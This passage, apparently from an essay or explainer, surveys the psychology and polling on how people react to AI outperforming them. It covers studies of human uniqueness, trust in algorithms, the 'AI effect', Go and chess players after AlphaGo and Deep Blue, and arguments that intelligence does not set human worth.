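The comparison would change if people also became more intelligent, but biological methods are slow. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score out of ten would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Better genetic predictions would increase that gain, but the children would still need 20 years or more to grow up. Brain implants have so far mostly restored lost abilities. One reported in 2023 let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation.

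Even a large improvement wouldn't show up in the average IQ, because publishers would reset the norms and the mean would return to 100.

AI is itself the form of human enhancement that already works. Alpöge with Claude was a better number theorist than Alpöge alone, and for now perhaps better than Claude alone. Chess suggests that any advantage over AI alone may not last. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. But today's best programs are so strong that a human partner who overrules one is usually making a mistake.

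## How do people react to being told that machines are smarter?

People who read about advances in AI tend to put more value on what they think machines lack, such as love or a sense of humour, but they still value logic and language. In surveys, people are about evenly split on whether AI thinks better than the average person. Among people whom machines have outperformed at their own work, reactions range from giving up to working harder.

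### What people value after reading about AI

When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people kept bringing up what AI couldn't do. They then ran five studies with 5,111 participants in all. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they began by asking about 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI are of 20 things. The participants rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly higher on ten of them, including logic, language and memory. The gap was large on the other ten, which included humour, morality and love.

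Around 800 people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 traits is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the traits that machines seemed to lack. In a later experiment, telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

The effect has appeared repeatedly, but it could be small. With 400 people in each group, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations is enough for statistical significance.

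Santoro and Monin had also expected people to play down the traits that humans share with AI. But they report in a summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, that people who read about clever machines still thought logic was just as essential to being human. Hurt pride is therefore only one possible explanation for the results. Reading about AI may instead have brought to mind the traits that set humans apart, much as someone who has just read about bats will probably think of feathers before wings when asked what makes a bird a bird.

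The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar. The list of traits that machines seemed to lack included having a personality, but many people who talk to chatbots every day might now say that machines have one.

Art provides a cleaner test, because researchers can change the label and keep the work the same. *Defending humankind* describes four experiments with 1,708 participants. People liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI. They also found it less creative and felt less awe, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. These results show that a belief about who made something can change how good it seems. Some of this effect may be reasonable, since people also admire a painting for what it took to make.

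### Rivals that seem human

People don't always dislike machines that they see as a threat to human uniqueness. In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), some participants came to believe that robots could have conscious minds. They rated the threat to human distinctiveness at 5.06 on average, against 4.08 in the other group. But they also expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff, and were more interested in having a robot as a companion.

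*AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people attribute a humanlike mind to AI with social and emotional skills, and then judge real people to be less human. In one study described in LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, participants who had watched robots dance were more willing to support replacing workers' meals with shakes. When the robots had extreme abilities that no human has, people instead seemed more human by comparison. If this holds more widely, hearing that a machine is a very good listener may lower people's regard for one another more than hearing that it is better at mathematics than any human.

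Losing to a machine may also hurt less than losing to a person. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found in 2019 that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but preferred a robot when they imagined losing their own job. A robot threatened their self-worth less because they compared themselves with it less. This fits the psychologist Abraham Tesser's older theory that another person's success hurts most when that person is close to us and succeeds at something we pride ourselves on. A robot can be better than a translator at translating, but it is not close to the translator in this sense.

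### Trust in a better machine

People sometimes reject a machine that they know is better. In a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting mistakes were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

In other experiments, people prefer the machine's advice. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them change their answer. People moved about 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and about 30% when they thought it came from other people. One likely reason this result differs from the earlier experiments is that Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, and people seem to forgive a mistake more easily in a person than in a machine.

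A Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans what they would want if AI had been proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Using both helps if the doctor catches what the AI misses, but the doctor may also overrule the AI when it is right. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations on average. The losses came mainly where the AI alone outperformed the person alone.

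People also trust AI too much, and may take credit for its work and come away feeling cleverer. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from a law school entrance exam with ChatGPT's help. The participants scored about three points higher than people normally do without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. It also reports that they were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it.

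### What people think of AI's intelligence

In July 2026, a third of Americans said that AI currently thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse, and 25% said about the same, according to YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*. The 1,110 respondents also compared AI with themselves and with 13 public figures. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only public figure whom more people placed above AI than below it. Respondents were also more likely to say that AI thinks better than they do than to say it thinks worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pride makes everyone deny this.

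These answers partly reflect what respondents think of the people in the comparison. 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% said the same about Joe Biden, with Democrats and Republicans each much more likely to say this about the other party's politician. Many people evidently also take "thinking" to mean more than answering questions. AI's lead over the average toddler was 45 points, so at most about 72% of Americans said AI thinks better than a toddler, and more than a quarter did not.

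The wording of the question matters a great deal. A few months earlier, only 10% had told YouGov (2026) that AI is already more intelligent than people. That question asked about "people" rather than the average person, and about intelligence rather than thinking. YouGov had asked the same question a year before:

| Will AI eventually become more intelligent than people? | March 2025 | Around 1 April 2026 |
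| --- | --- | --- |
| It already is | 13% | 10% |
| Very likely | 25% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 22% | 24% |
| Not very likely | 15% | 13% |
| Not likely at all | 9% | 14% |
| Not sure | 17% | 19% |

The share who thought it had happened or was at least somewhat likely fell from 60% in YouGov (2025) to 54%, during a year when the models improved enormously. Sampling error could nearly account for that drop, but it can't explain the rise in outright disbelief from 9% to 14%. My best guess is that the cause was mood, but the two polls can't confirm that.

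Attitudes to AI did worsen over the same period. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and people who resent a technology may be reluctant to call it intelligent. Gallup also asked how AI compares with people at particular tasks. Since 2023, the share who say it is worse has fallen seven points for driving a car and five for giving medical advice, but most of those who changed their minds now say it is equal, not better.

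Some people think machines have very little mind. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities and placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in their capacity to plan and act. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. A person can hold that view and also expect ChatGPT to beat them in an exam without contradiction.

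Worry about AI is more common than enthusiasm. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% are more excited and 37% feel both equally. In a 2026 YouGov poll that let people choose several feelings, 54% chose "cautious", 31% "curious", 23% "scared", 16% "excited" and 11% "indifferent". All five figures were within four points of the previous year's.

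### "That was never real intelligence"

The computer scientist Larry Tesler is known for saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. People in the field call this habit of redefining intelligence the AI effect, a name that Santoro and Monin borrowed for a slightly different finding. Doing long sums quickly was a sign of intelligence before computers could do it. Chess was next to lose that status, and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, may be losing it too. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that judges who chatted with a person and GPT-4.5 picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but few people took this as proof that it could think.

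One explanation is pride. *The Eternal Robot* suggests that accepting another kind of being as an equal could threaten people's self-esteem, so they look for differences, and object that a machine that plays Go isn't really intelligent if it can't play the guitar. In the experiment, 481 people imagined a robot whose parts were exchanged for human ones in 20 steps. Even after the last step, they did not regard it as fully human. This shows how firmly people hold on to the original category, but pride can't fully explain it, because they responded in much the same way to a human who gradually became a robot.

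The other explanation is that people learned something about the test. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue later beat the world champion without it, so anyone who had shared his view had a good reason to change their mind about chess as a test of intelligence.

A test can lose much of its value as evidence in this way. Suppose someone thinks a new machine has a 10% chance of having broad ability. They also think that 90% of machines with broad ability would pass a certain test, but only 5% of machines without it. If the machine passes, the chance that it has broad ability rises to 67%. If they then learn that 60% of machines without broad ability would also pass, the same result raises the chance from 10% to only 14%.

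The revision is sound only if people have other evidence that a narrow machine can pass the test. With Deep Blue this was easy, since anybody could see that it couldn't hold a conversation. But if someone decides that the machine must be narrow because it is a machine, and so the test must be bad, no test could ever change their mind. Monin describes how people dismiss each advance as "just mimicry and pattern matching". As Simmons points out, people also learn by imitation, so anyone who makes this objection needs to say what a person does that the machine doesn't.

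It helps if critics say in advance what would count as intelligence. Chollet did so with his puzzles, and his later tests were harder in ways he had already described as important. Someone who said in 2024 that a machine would need real intelligence to prove a famous conjecture, and who now calls such proofs mere search, has more to explain. A person may also look for flaws in a test because the result hurt their pride, and find a real one.

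### People whom machines have overtaken

Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players of his generation, lost to AlphaGo four games to one in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a long dispute with South Korea's Go association, but in later interviews he gave AI as the reason. He had thought of Go as a kind of art made by two people, and he could no longer enjoy it.

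Other players reacted differently. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, cried during his 2017 loss to AlphaGo and said it had become like a god of Go, but he kept competing. Fan Hui, the European champion, lost 5–0 to an early version and then joined the AlphaGo team as an adviser. Over the following months, he practised against the program and his world ranking rose from 633rd to the 300s.

Professional Go players as a group got better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to judge how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Some of the improvement must be imitation, since players who copy a program will do well when a similar program judges their moves. But players also tried more moves that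 nobody had played before, and these were better than new moves used to be. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 moves and found the largest gains early in the game and among younger players.

Chess players have had longer to adjust. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov suggested that people had secretly helped it, though his 2017 book *Deep Thinking* is much more generous to the machine. A phone can now beat any grandmaster, and chess is more popular than ever. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, helped by the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Many of those accounts are surely inactive, but people evidently still enjoy playing chess and watching others play, even though machines are better at it.

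Chess and Go may be too comforting as examples, because their point is the contest between people. People pay translators for the translation, not to watch a human produce it. Mathematics is somewhere in between. In a 1994 essay, the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians are trying to produce human understanding, and that a proof is only a means to it. He thought this explained the unease in 1976 when a computer helped prove the four-colour theorem, since few people doubted the theorem but they wanted to know why it was true.

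Some responses to the proofs of 2026 fit Thurston's account, such as Moshkovitz's complaint that one was badly written and Tao's worry about running out of problems that people can learn from solving. But a mathematician who hoped to be the first to prove something loses that chance once a machine proves it, however well someone later explains the proof.

Programmers are going through this now. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026), George Hotz, a programmer who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, describes AI models overtaking him at several parts of his work within a few weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra often writes better short pieces of code than he would, and a Gemini model writes better low-level code for graphics chips. Fable 5.2, directing a group of other models, built server software that performed better than anything he could have produced in the same time.

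Hotz reacted worst at 15, when he read an essay by Yudkowsky about machines that would surpass people at everything, became depressed and started failing his classes. He has had 22 years to make peace with the idea and thinks he has. More recently he expected progress to level off, which he now calls "dumb". He is afraid of what somebody with a decisive lead in AI might do, but he is also grateful that he got to learn how the machines work, and he writes, "I want to find out what happens." He walks around Istanbul among people who, as far as he can tell, have no idea that anything is about to happen.

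Denial, grief, fear and curiosity all appear in that one short post, so they don't work well as labels for types of people. People may also feel relief. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 36% of Americans chose the statement that AI will free people from routine tasks and let them find greater purpose. The other 64% expected it to undermine their sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks.

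### Intelligence and human worth

People rarely mind being told that a machine is stronger than they are, but they are more likely to mind being told it is smarter, partly because intelligence has so often been treated as a measure of a person's worth. Early testers in the United States used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" as technical terms for people with low mental ages, and all three soon became insults. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state called feeble-minded, partly because of a test that gave her a mental age of nine. Binet, who designed his test to help children, had objected years earlier to the "brutal pessimism" of people who thought a low score settled a child's future.

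Schools and employers still reward the abilities that IQ tests measure. Someone who has been praised for being clever since childhood and earns a living by it has reason to take being compared with a machine personally.

But most arguments for human equality don't claim that people are equally intelligent, because they aren't. Thomas Jefferson, who enslaved hundreds of people, nevertheless wrote in an 1809 letter that whatever Black people's degree of talent, "it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him the master of anyone else.

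Philosophers and religious traditions have offered several grounds for equality. Jeremy Bentham thought the question was whether a being can suffer, not whether it can reason, and Peter Singer argues from this that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. Many religious traditions hold that every person has the same value to God. Immanuel Kant based human dignity on the capacity to act morally, and John Rawls explained how people can have such a capacity to different degrees and still be equals. All points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are nearer the centre. In the same way, he thought, everyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice is owed equal justice.

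Each of these views has critics. Rawls's has trouble with people whose disabilities leave them below the minimum, and some people object that Singer's extends to animals, though Singer intends it to. Other thinkers did tie standing to reason. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery by claiming that some people lacked the ability to deliberate. But on any of the grounds for equality above, a more intelligent being would not change what people are owed. People who meet Rawls's minimum, for instance, would still meet it. Whether the machine itself is owed equal treatment is a separate question. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 55% of Americans said AI systems should have no legal rights even if they became conscious, and 14% said they should.

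Equal worth doesn't guarantee an income or any influence over what happens next. People who fear losing work or power to more capable machines aren't confused about human dignity, and arguments about dignity won't address their fear.

### Feelings as evidence

A reaction is evidence for a claim only if people would be less likely to react that way if the claim were false. The participants who read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" were responding to what the article said, so they would have answered the same way if every advance in it had been made up. Their discomfort is therefore not evidence for or against the claim, and neither is anybody's excitement. Hotz, a skilled programmer, had just tested the models when he expressed alarm, but the evidence is in his test results and would be just as strong if they had delighted him.

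People's feelings about the claim that machines are smarter affect which evidence they look for. Someone who dislikes the claim may hold machines to a standard that people don't meet, for instance by dismissing a model over one silly mistake on a type of question that human raters get wrong more often. They may also drop a test as soon as a machine passes it. Someone who likes the claim is more likely to read a score of 136 on a few dozen puzzles as a rank among all people, or to assume that a system that can prove theorems can also run a company. They may also stop checking the system's work.

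Both sides can misuse psychology by dismissing a claim because of the speaker's motives. A sceptic may be protecting their pride and still be right that a model can't read a photograph. Altman had a product to sell when he said that AI was now mostly smarter than the smartest scientists, but that has no bearing on whether his models can prove theorems those scientists couldn't. Some people also believe whatever is hardest to accept, as if being right required courage. But a painful claim can be false, and someone who accepts it because it is painful is letting their feelings decide as much as someone who rejects it for the same reason.
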